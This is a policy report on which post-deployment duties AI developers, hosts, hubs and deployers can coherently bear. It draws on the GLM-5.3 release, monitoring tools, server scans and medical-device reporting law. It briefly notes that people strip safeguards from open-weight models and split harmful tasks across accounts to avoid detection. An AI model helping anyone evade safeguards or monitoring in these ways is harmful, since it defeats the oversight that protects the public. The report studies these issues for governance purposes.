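# Post-deployment duties for AI developers who cannot see how their models are used

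## What are post-deployment duties, and when does one make sense?

A post-deployment duty is something a party must do after an AI model is available to others, such as monitor its use, report serious accidents, check who the customers are, or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Regulators now rely heavily on such duties, and *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) documents this across several regimes. The EU's AI Act has monitoring and serious-incident reporting rules for high-risk systems, though these do not yet apply. In the US, the AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST calls for continuous monitoring, risk response and controlled decommissioning.

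Many such rules are written for a company that keeps control of its product. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) objects that policy proposals too often imagine a single company that builds a product, controls its distribution and governs what happens downstream. Many AI developers are not in that position. Some can read every prompt, others see little beyond a customer's account, and a developer that publishes its model for download may see only the number of downloads. Makers of medical devices and exporters of dual-use items (things with both civilian and weapons uses) also lose sight of what they sell, and the law has long placed duties on them anyway.

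### One model, three routes

On August 14, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a large language model that is very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, it gave access only to selected security partners. Z.ai then widened access and later released the weights. By early September, people could use GLM-5.3 in three ways.

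A customer could use the model through Z.ai's API, sending requests over the internet to a service that Z.ai runs, while the weights stay with the company. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do: monitor usage, impose rate limits, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model.

They could also go to a hosting company, which runs the published weights on its own servers and sells access. The request then goes to the host, and Z.ai may never learn of it. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* counted 24 providers of GLM-5.3, including Z.ai, with 28 separate access points. Sometimes another company stands between the customer and the host. Microsoft Azure's *FW GLM 5.3*, an entry in Microsoft's model catalogue, lists Z.ai as the author and Fireworks as the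 publisher, and the model runs on Fireworks' infrastructure. A bank that picks the model from that catalogue may never deal with Z.ai.

They could also download the weights. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes models, showed 410,074 downloads in the preceding month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which are compressed to run on less hardware. The download count doesn't measure the number of users, since one person may download the files ten times and one copy may serve thousands of people. If a small software firm downloads a copy, fine-tunes it (trains it further on the firm's own data) and builds the result into a product, neither Z.ai nor Hugging Face is involved after the download.

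Few hobbyists will pay for the hardware needed to run the largest models they can download. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the processors needed to run DeepSeek v3, another very large open-weight model, at $256,000 or more, excluding servers. But this expense protects less than it seems to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, points out that a well-equipped team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version, which people without those skills can then download.

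Six parties appear along these routes.

| Party | What it does | In the case of GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| API provider | Runs a model and lets customers send it requests | Z.ai, on its own service |
| Open-weight releaser | Publishes a model's weights for anyone to download | Z.ai again |
| Model hub | Stores models that others upload and offers them for download | Hugging Face |
| Hosting company | Runs other developers' models for paying customers | Fireworks, Together AI and others |
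| Deployer | Puts a model to use in a product or service | The bank; the small software firm |
| Downstream modifier | Changes a released model and may pass it on | The makers of the fine-tuned and quantized versions |

One company can hold several of these roles. Z.ai holds two, and Hugging Face both distributes models and lets people run them, as *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) notes. That report, written for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, maps more roles than the table above, from chip makers and data suppliers to app stores and social networks. It observes that a hosting service on which users run models directly may be able to monitor usage much as an application developer can. This matters for allocating duties because what a party can do depends on whether requests pass through its machines, and its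 place in the chain is a poor guide to that.

"Deployer" can mean different things in the law and the literature. The AI Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find these terms unhelpful and keep "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model to a particular purpose. The table uses the word more broadly, for anyone who puts a model to use in a product or service, which covers both meanings.

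### Five families of duty

Duties to *monitor* come first in practice, since much else depends on them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data needed for monitoring into three kinds: where a model has been integrated and how much it is used, how it is used inside particular applications, and what impacts and incidents have occurred. No one party has all three. For example, a deployer may have excellent records of its own application but not know that many other firms have encountered the same fault.

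Duties to *report* require a party to tell a regulator or another company in the chain what it has learned. The AI Act's scheme for high-risk systems starts with deployers, the parties closest to the use. They must monitor the system, keep the logs under their control and, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains, notify the provider of a serious incident before they notify the authorities. Developers also write their own procedures. About half of the company policies examined in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) described a dedicated framework for responding to and investigating incidents, though actual practice may be better or worse than the published policies.

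*Vetting* means checking who a customer is and what they intend, before or during access. Z.ai vetted users when it let only chosen security partners try GLM-5.3, but it could not do the same for the 410,074 downloads. Tse and colleagues conclude that customer checks on open-weight models have to shift from developers to the platforms that distribute the models and the companies that deploy them.

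Duties to *restrict use* cover written rules and technical barriers. A usage policy forbids certain uses, but it binds people only through a contract or licence. A filter or rate limit makes those uses harder. When someone downloads a model's weights, the licence text can accompany them, but anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off a separate filter.

The gap between routes is widest for the last family, duties to *correct or withdraw*. An API provider can fix a fault on its own servers, and every customer gets the fix at once. A releaser can publish a better version, but as Tse and colleagues observe, the update helps only where downstream developers adopt it. The releaser also can't take the old version back.

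The families of duties depend on one another. A company that does not monitor has little to report, and one that never asked who its customers were will struggle to warn them of a defect. A legislature that drops one duty as impractical may also weaken another.

### Three conditions

A duty can be desirable and still make no sense for the party that bears it. A *coherent duty* meets three conditions:

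- Knowledge: the party can learn of the trigger, the event that sets the duty off, at proportionate cost.
- Power: the act that the duty requires is one the party can perform.
- Checking: an outsider can establish whether the party performed it.

This working test is meant for comparing duties across very different parties and has no legal standing. It is easiest to understand through invented rules that fail it.

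If a law orders open-weight releasers to alert the police within a day whenever someone uses a downloaded copy to write ransomware, they lack the knowledge to comply because they receive no signal from that copy. If the law orders them to delete every copy in the world within three days of a regulator's notice, they lack the power to comply because they cannot reach copies held by others. If API providers must give each worrying prompt careful thought and keep no record of having done so, outsiders cannot check whether they complied.

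Each condition is imprecise. The knowledge condition depends on what a party *can* learn, not just what it already knows, and deciding what is "proportionate" takes considerable judgement. A regulator might fairly expect a large API provider to spend millions on detecting when its models help someone with biological weapons, but could hardly expect the same of a volunteer who has fine-tuned a model to write poetry.

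People can also disagree about whether a developer has the power to carry out a duty, as they did in California. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing a draft amendment to the state's AI Transparency Act. The draft would have made developers revoke the licences of downstream users who failed to meet certain obligations. The coalition objected that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software, responded with a template letter for Californians to send to their state senators. The Conservancy wrote that the companies appear to be misreading open-source licensing on purpose to fight a law they dislike. It added that none of them currently releases a complete generative AI system under an open-source licence, and that even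 the strictest such licences already allow for laws of this kind.

The Conservancy has a point, because a releaser picks its own licence and could pick one that allows revocation. A releaser can therefore comply with a duty to revoke, provided it has legal notice of that duty before the release. But it can't comply with a duty to stop the use, because revoking the licence ends the user's permission and leaves the file on their disk.

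Outsiders have started to check whether developers carry out post-deployment duties. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on seven indicators of post-deployment monitoring, including whether they disclose a protocol for reporting misuse and a way for users to send feedback. An index of disclosures can establish that a protocol exists, but checking whether anyone followed it in a particular case would require access to logs or an auditor inside the company.

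When a duty fails the test, another party on the route could often bear it coherently, or the same party could at an earlier moment, so failure does not mean that nobody should bear it. Passing the test is also not enough to justify a duty, since the burdens of a workable duty can outweigh its benefits.

### Responsibility and control

The idea behind the first two conditions also has supporters outside AI companies' legal departments. Slater argues that obligations should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control", though he does not want open models exempt. His example is a 2025 California law that requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but a volunteer-maintained Linux distribution may have no central accounts to attach an age to. The legislature revised the law to exclude those who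 distribute an operating system under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it, which left the duty with companies that could perform it.

*Responsibility follows control*, a July 2026 essay by the founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, applies the same idea to each party involved with open-weight models. A model developer controls training, testing, documentation and the decision to release. A repository controls what it displays about a model's origin, which security checks it runs on uploaded files and what access restrictions it offers. The builder of a product decides what data and tools the model can reach, which actions need a person's approval and what gets logged. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. The essay proposes legal obligations for each party, much as the law sets separate rules for car makers, drivers and the bars that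 serve drivers.

Both writers favour openness, so the principle suits their side, but it also has support from elsewhere. Reed and colleagues, who study regulated firms that use AI, cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor for the view that accountability is coherent only where one entity has both knowledge and control. In AI supply chains, these tend to be split between different parties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how the models are used. Users know that, but may not know the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues also warn that when AI systems act autonomously, even the party closest to the use may be unable to foresee what the systems will do, which complicates any allocation of accountability.

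The three conditions depart from Slater's formula in two ways. First, they replace "actual knowledge", which in law means what a party in fact knows, with "can learn", because a duty tied to actual knowledge alone would not reach a company that could have found out at little expense but did not bother. Second, they add the checking condition, for reasons as much commercial as legal. Where nobody can verify performance, a firm that spends money on compliance loses out to one that only claims to comply.

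### The objection from choice

A developer chooses to lose sight of how its model is used when it publishes the weights. Z.ai acknowledged before it published GLM-5.3's weights that it would not be able to control how people modified or used them. A test based on knowledge and power seems to impose the fewest duties on the developer that gave up the most of both, and critics can fairly say that a party should not escape a duty by making itself unable to perform it.

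*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* agrees with the advocates of control that a developer loses all control over a downloaded copy, but concludes that developers should not release the most capable class of models as open weights at all. *Responsibility follows control* concedes that release could be the last point at which anyone has meaningful control over a model that makes mass-casualty harm much easier. It would let governments block such a release on clear evidence that blocking would reduce the danger. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* raises the opposite concern, that rules closed developers can easily meet put open developers at a lasting disadvantage.

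The test leaves room for duties before release, when the developer still has both knowledge and power. Those duties may or may not be enough to answer the objection that the test rewards developers for not looking at how their models are used. That is easier to judge duty by duty, so this report discusses the objection in full after it covers the duties.

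## What can each party see once a model is in use?

Whether a party can meet the knowledge condition of a coherent duty depends on what it can observe. The table shows what each party can usually observe, before any contract or technical choice narrows it.

| Party | Sees directly | Can infer | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| API provider | Prompts, outputs, accounts, payments | The likely purpose of a request; accounts that act together | What happens to an output; the end users behind a deployer's product; steps of a task done elsewhere |
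| Hosting company | The same, for the models it runs | The same | The same, plus use of those models on other hosts |
| Open-weight releaser | Downloads, public derivatives, traffic on its own API, public reports | Rough popularity; common kinds of adaptation | Prompts sent to downloaded copies; private derivatives |
| Model hub | Uploads, documentation, download logs, access forms | Which models are spreading; which ones derive from which | Anything people do with a file after downloading it |
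| Deployer | Its own users, their requests and what its product does with the outputs | Whether a fault comes from the model or from its own product | Other deployers' experience of the same model |
| Downstream modifier | Its own changes and tests; downloads, if it publishes | Much the same as a releaser | Use of the copies that others take |

A company with several roles, such as Z.ai, combines the rows.

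### API providers and hosting companies

Each API request carries a key that identifies the account to bill, and the provider can also see what the customer asked and what the model returned. Providers differ in how much of this they keep and for how long. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews the records AI companies keep, OpenAI logs all use of its API by default and holds those logs, including prompts and responses, for 30 days unless the law requires longer. Google's cloud service for running models, Vertex AI, keeps prompt logs for 90 days when an automated classifier flags suspicious activity.

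Even a complete log doesn't show what happens to an output after the model produces it. If a customer asks for a convincing phishing email, the provider can read the email but can't tell whether a criminal sent it to a thousand pensioners or a company used it to train its staff. The provider often can't see end users either. When a bank builds a chatbot on the model, all the requests arrive under the bank's account, so the provider sees one customer even though a million people may be using the chatbot. Someone can also split a harmful task into steps that look harmless and send each from a different account or to a different provider.

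A hosting company has the same view, but only of the requests it handles. Twenty-four companies offer GLM-5.3, so each could have a small part of the evidence that people are misusing the model in some new way, without any of them having enough to notice.

Contracts can further limit what a provider sees. Under zero data retention, a provider agrees not to store a customer's prompts and outputs. OpenAI grants this only with its sales team's approval and extra contractual terms. The provider's servers still process every prompt, so an automated filter can check each one as it arrives. But without stored records, the provider can't compare today's request with last month's or reconstruct what happened before an accident.

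When a model provider keeps no record of how its model is used, a company that builds on the model may still have one. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025) describes how Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, has model providers agree not to store its customers' data. Salesforce can log the original prompt, a version with sensitive details masked, the output and a toxicity score. It keeps this audit data for 30 days for compliance, and customers decide how long to keep it in their own storage. A duty to retain evidence would therefore make sense for Salesforce, even though the model provider has nothing to retain.

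Resale through a cloud platform also moves the records away from the developer. Vertex AI always logs administrative changes, but customers have to turn on data-access logs separately, and default retention ranges from 30 to 400 days. What the developer learns depends on its contract with the platform. In a private deployment, where the model runs on the customer's own servers or in a sealed-off part of a cloud, the developer may see little more than the contract and the payments.

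Developers publish little about what they see. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven developers submitted reports on themselves, and the index's researchers compiled the other six from public documents. On average, developers met 25% of the indicators on usage data, 29% on impact and 43% on post-deployment monitoring. None gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

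These scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may know a lot about how its models are used and keep it private. But some companies do lack the information. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they don't have information from deployers about how heavily customers use their models and for what. Both were among the Index's top three scorers, so general secrecy is an unlikely explanation.

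### Usage analysis without reading conversations

A provider that stores conversations still can't have its staff read millions of them a day, and many users would object if it tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, presented the system that Anthropic built to get around this. Clio uses AI models to summarise conversations and shows analysts only the patterns:

1. A model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
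2. Software turns the topic descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the meanings are similar, and groups neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
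6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something much more specific.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned them to the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A separate audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that price, a large provider would struggle to argue that learning how its models are generally used is disproportionately expensive.

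Clio also helps detect tasks split across accounts, where the coordination doesn't show in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam on the free version of Claude.ai, and banned them. If the accounts were spread across several companies, no single company would see the coordination, since each would analyse only its own traffic.

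The published analysis has two large gaps. It covers individual users of Claude.ai but leaves out business customers, everyone using the API and customers with zero data retention, where the provider can see least about the end user. It also leaves out rare cases, because a cluster must reach a minimum size to be included. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 chats as an example of this minimum. A single user's request for instructions to make a nerve agent would fall below it, so a provider needs a separate classifier to catch individual dangerous requests.

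*CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from summaries like these. Clio's protections are heuristic. They worked in Anthropic's tests, but there is no proof that they always will. *Urania* (2025) introduced a system built on differential privacy, which gives a mathematical guarantee. In its basic form, differential privacy requires that, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, the probability of any given result from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. When ε is small, an outsider who reads the results can learn very little about whether any particular person was in the data.

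Google has since applied Urania to its image tool, Nano Banana, because its own rules kept researchers from viewing individual images and conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that an attack to detect whether a given conversation was in Urania's data revealed little compared with the alternatives. Evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those from a system without the privacy guarantee. Privacy is becoming a weaker reason not to know broadly what people use a model for, though it is still a good reason not to read their conversations.

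### What downloads and derivatives reveal

An open-weight releaser that wants the same broad picture has to start from much poorer data. The best study of downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), uses Hugging Face's complete weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025. It counts at most one download per user per day and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which leaves 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

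Even these cleaned figures overstate the use of some old models, because automated software keeps downloading them. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests. To reduce the problem, Longpre and colleagues built a second measure that counts only downloads made within a year of the model's creation. They treat the result as the best available proxy for adoption, though it can't show how often anyone runs a model, or why.

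A developer that monitors only its own model page will also miss many of the people who have its model. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the largest share of downloads, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models to run on personal computers. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%, and the account for Qwen, Alibaba's model family, had 4.6%.

Researchers track these adapted versions largely through labels. *The ATOM Report* (2026) identifies derivatives by a Hugging Face tag that names the parent model. It counts only those with more than five downloads and excludes versions that merely repackage a model to run locally. A developer can easily do the same for its own models because Hugging Face makes this information public. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the site, lists what anyone can retrieve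 for each one, including author, creation date, type of task, downloads and tags. But someone who has fine-tuned a model to write malware has good reason to leave off the parent's name or share the file elsewhere.

The hub knows somewhat more than the releaser. Longpre and colleagues note that the public download figures are less precise than Hugging Face's internal ones, from which they could remove repeat downloads by the same user. If a developer restricts access to a model, users have to log in and submit some details before downloading it, which gives the hub and the developer a name or an email address for whoever downloads it from the hub. Neither learns what that person does with the model or whom they pass it on to.

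### Scanning the internet for running models

Researchers can find some downloaded models by looking for the servers that run them. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machine, has no built-in login. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but a common way of installing it on servers opens it to the internet, as do the setups in many online tutorials. Anyone who finds such a server can list the models on it.

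Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for Ollama servers every day for a year from February 14, 2025, missing three days to technical failures. They scanned all addresses in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, and asked each Ollama server that answered for its software version and list of models. They found servers at 152,137 addresses over the year and at 16,059 on the last day. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, while a tenth appeared on 90 days or more. One machine can change address many times, so the yearly total is a poor guide to the number of machines.

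The scans give a releaser a rough idea of market share. Llama models made up 46% of all the model listings that Xu and colleagues recorded, and the Qwen2 family 21%. The scans also show whether people install fixes. For each of five known security flaws in Ollama, the researchers rechecked addresses running a version older than the fix at the end of the study. Between 0.43% and 2.9% had upgraded, and many of the others had disappeared.

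*Silent Brothers*, a separate study by the security organisation SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, reports similar findings on a larger scale. It covers 175,000 servers in 130 countries over 293 days, with a core of 23,000 accounting for most of the activity. Nearly half the servers could call tools, meaning the model could run code or interact with other systems.

Both scans cover only servers whose owners left them open, mostly by accident. A careful criminal would put the model behind a firewall, where neither scan could find it. The scans are also more informative about small models than about those that worry regulators most. The most common model in Xu and colleagues' data was a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3. Even a perfect scan would not show a releaser what people were doing with the models, because a list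 of installed models contains no prompts.

Cloud companies are better placed to act on such findings. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of the observations in *Ollama in the Wild*, weighted by how long each address stayed online. These companies know which customer rents each machine and could warn those who have left a server open, without reading anything the model produces.

### Monitoring without prompts

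Since releasers can't see prompts, it may seem that a duty to monitor use makes no sense for them. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* suggests otherwise. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Measure 3.5 commits signatories to post-market monitoring, which is the systematic collection of information about a product after its release. It lists eleven example methods for them to take into account. Sorted by whether they need access to prompts, they look like this:

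| Access to prompts | Methods in Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Not needed | Collecting end-user feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident reporting forms; bug bounties; community evaluations and leaderboards; dialogue with affected groups; watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media; supporting outside research |
| Helpful but not essential | Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions and the incidents that follow |
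| Needed | Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of inputs and outputs; monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden reasoning |

Eight of the eleven need no prompts. A releaser can open a reporting channel, pay people who find flaws and search criminal forums for its model's name. It can also learn of some breaches from news reports or the police, even if an API provider would find more in its logs. The Code limits its example of hidden reasoning to models whose weights cannot be downloaded.

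So an open-weight releaser can have a duty to monitor, but a weaker one. Most of its methods depend on somebody else noticing a problem and choosing to report it. Such reports can be enough to reveal a new kind of fault, but they're much less useful for estimating how common the fault is, because the releaser doesn't know how many people use the model without trouble. The duty should therefore cover running reporting channels and following up on reports, without assuming that the releaser can measure rates of misuse.

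Two other parts of Measure 3.5 affect releasers. A signatory that offers its own product built on the model must include that product in its monitoring, so publishing the weights would not excuse a company from monitoring its own API. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions. Publishing the weights counts as one way to do this under the Code, which makes the duty easier for releasers to meet. In most cases, though, they must also provide a version with the fewest safety measures, which they may not have published.

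The Code binds only the developers who sign it, though the AI Act's own obligations don't depend on signing. By late 2025, IBM had signed, but the other four open-weight developers in the Transparency Index (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) had not. A later section covers the reporting rules that signatories must follow when monitoring turns up a serious incident.

### Indirect signals, watermarks and fingerprints

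Tse and colleagues suggest three further sources of information in their framework for open-weight models. A releaser can study abuse of comparable closed models and infer how people might be misusing downloaded ones. It can inspect the altered versions that others publish. It can also join schemes in which companies warn one another of new risks and respond to incidents together. They accept that these sources still leave a releaser with an incomplete view of how its model is used, but think that they can reveal classes of misuse.

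The first of these is probably the least reliable. A company with only open models has no abuse logs from closed ones and would need a competitor to share them. The people who misuse downloaded models may also differ from those caught on an API, since avoiding detection is one reason to download a model. Inspecting public derivatives is more promising because anyone can test them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A releaser could test the most popular ones made from its own model to learn how effective its safeguards are in practice.

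Watermarks and fingerprints could help identify an unlabelled model. Some watermarks nudge the model's word choices, as it generates text, into a pattern that a detector can find. Anyone who runs the model themselves can switch this off. More durable watermarks are built into the weights, for example as an unusual response to a secret prompt or a faint pattern across the parameters. Fingerprinting methods instead use existing similarities between two sets of weights to test statistically whether they were trained independently.

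Casper and colleagues find serious limits in both approaches. Watermarks meant to trace a model's outputs can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as quantization, fine-tuning or merging the model with another. Comparing the weights of one pair of models takes little compute, but mapping all of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with thousands of new models arriving on some days. Existing methods also work poorly for models with several parents and for distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs.

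Developers don't appear to use these tools much. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most-downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, and none of the reports mentioned methods for tracing a model's origin. The same was true of the image and video models they examined, which they chose because people commonly use them for deepfakes. The developers may have used such methods without reporting them.

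The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* is more hopeful about these techniques. It compares them to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which remains useful even though careful offenders can wear gloves. According to the paper, the main obstacle is getting the platforms that distribute models to adopt them. But these fingerprints identify the model, not the person who used it. An investigator who finds a suspicious copy on a seized computer might be able to tell Z.ai that it came from GLM-5.3, but Z.ai would have no record of who had been running it or what they had asked.

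## How do medical device makers learn of faults in products they have sold?

A company that sells insulin pumps can't watch patients use them, so it learns of a failure only if somebody tells it. Device law in the United States and the EU therefore requires or encourages parties closer to the patient, such as hospitals and importers, to pass on what they learn. The manufacturer has to keep a channel open for their reports, investigate them and inform a regulator. A developer that releases open-weight models has a similar problem, so these rules are a natural precedent for AI.

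### Who must report in the United States

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) contains the main American rules, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. A manufacturer must report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again.

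The deadline runs from the day the manufacturer "becomes aware" of the event, which usually means the day any employee gets information that reasonably suggests it happened. If a nurse complains to a sales representative on Monday, the deadline runs from Monday, even if the representative doesn't tell the safety department until Friday. The company need not be sure that its device was to blame, and a report is not necessarily an admission of fault.

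Most reports are due within 30 calendar days. The limit falls to five working days if the event calls for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or if FDA has asked in writing for such reports. Hospitals, importers and distributors have separate duties:

| Party | What it must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 working days if urgent |
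| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | Deaths | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| | Serious injuries | The manufacturer, or FDA if the facility doesn't know who that is | 10 working days |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| | Dangerous malfunctions | The manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Distributor | Nothing, but it must keep records of complaints | | |

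Hospitals normally send reports of serious injuries only to the manufacturer, so FDA relies on the manufacturer to pass them on. Doctors' offices and patients, including patients whose pump fails at home, can report voluntarily but have no duty to. The duty therefore falls on places with staff who can recognise a device fault.

A company that repackages or relabels a device for distribution counts as a manufacturer and has all of a manufacturer's duties. A similar rule for AI would cover Hugging Face accounts that repackage models, such as lmstudio-community. That could be useful because people who get a model there may never visit the original developer's page.

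### What a manufacturer should find out

Once a manufacturer knows of an event, it has to learn more. According to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, the report must include all the required information that is "reasonably known" to the company. This covers:

- anything in its possession
- anything it can get by contacting the hospital, importer or other person who first reported the event
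- anything it can get by analysing, testing or otherwise evaluating the device.

The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause. If it can't complete the report, it has to explain why and describe what it did to get the missing information. A hospital has to follow up only within its own facility.

This standard combines actual and constructive knowledge. A manufacturer doesn't break the reporting rule by failing to discover a death that nobody mentioned to it. But once an employee hears of the death, the law treats the company as knowing whatever a phone call or a test would have revealed. This limits the manufacturer's work, because it has to investigate only events it already knows about, but it also means that a company can reduce its workload by being hard to contact.

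A developer that releases open weights could meet a similar standard. Suppose a clinic tells Z.ai that GLM-5.3, running on the clinic's own servers, recommended a fatal dose of a drug. Z.ai can't look up the prompt, but it can ask the clinic for the prompt, the settings and any changes the clinic made to the model. It can then try the prompt on its own copy, perhaps many times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. This is easier in one respect than investigating a pump, because Z.ai still has the weights it published, while the hospital may have thrown the pump away.

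FDA can also check whether a manufacturer has done this work. The company must keep a file on each event, including its deliberations about whether to report it, and let FDA staff inspect and copy the file. An inspector can therefore question a decision not to report. The company must keep the file for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer.

Under the eCFR's *Control of records*, a manufacturer must document how it reviewed any complaint about a possible failure to meet specifications. If it investigates the complaint or has to report it, it must also record the complainant's name and phone number, the details of the problem and any reply. Even manufacturers exempt from most of FDA's quality rules have to keep complaint files, according to the agency's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, so recording complaints seems to be the least that FDA expects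 of anyone who sells a finished device.

### Tracing a device after sale

Devices carry a unique device identifier on the label or package so that the manufacturer can tell exactly which product a complaint concerns. One part identifies the company responsible for the label and the version or model of the device. The other can include the batch, serial number, expiry date or date of manufacture.

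For some high-risk devices, the manufacturer must also know where each unit is. FDA can order this under the eCFR's *Medical Device Tracking Requirements* if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, if the device will stay in the body for more than a year, or if it keeps people alive outside a hospital or similar facility. Each distributor tells the manufacturer what it received and from whom. For a device meant for one patient, such as a pacemaker, the final distributor also reports the patient's name and address, unless the patient refuses.

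If FDA asks, the manufacturer normally has three working days to locate a tracked device that hasn't yet reached a patient, and ten working days to supply the details of one that has. It must audit its tracking data at least every six months for the first three years, and then at least once a year. If a distributor won't provide the required information, the manufacturer must take reasonable steps to get it and then notify FDA. The manufacturer can hire another firm to run the system, but it can't transfer the legal responsibility by contract.

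These records are most valuable when the manufacturer finds a fault. Under the eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*, a manufacturer that corrects or removes devices to reduce a health risk must report this to FDA within ten working days. The report must give the number of affected devices and the name and address of everyone the company supplied. FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* describes recalls as voluntary, though the agency can also order one.

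An AI developer could easily copy the first part of the device identifier. For example, it could publish a hash, a short code computed from the model's files, so that users could report exactly which release they had. But fine-tuning or quantizing the model would change the hash, and serial numbers have no real equivalent because all exact copies of a release are identical. If Z.ai found a defect in GLM-5.3, it could announce the defect but couldn't list the people who have the model.

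### The EU's more active approach

The American reporting rules mostly take effect after someone brings a problem to the manufacturer. The EU's device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), also requires manufacturers to look for problems. Each must have a post-market surveillance system based on a written plan. The plan covers complaints, serious and minor incidents, scientific literature, patient registers and public information about similar devices. If surveillance shows that preventive or corrective action is necessary, the manufacturer must take it and inform the authorities.

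Article 87 of the Regulation, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to report a serious incident as soon as they establish that their device caused it or reasonably could have. It also sets outer limits, counted from when they become aware of the incident:

- two days for a serious threat to public health
- ten days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health
- fifteen days for other serious incidents.

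A manufacturer that is still unsure at the deadline whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The AI Act sets similar deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing some of these rules. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, the fifteen-day limit would become thirty days and manufacturers would update their periodic safety reports less often. The shorter limits for deaths and public health threats would stay. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission made the proposal after an evaluation concluded that the current framework caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices.

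Manufacturers must also file trend reports under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*. These cover statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of minor incidents or expected side effects, if the increase could significantly change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer compares the figures with a rate it set in advance. An API provider could make a similar comparison using its own traffic, but a developer that releases its model for others to run couldn't, because it doesn't know how many people use the model.

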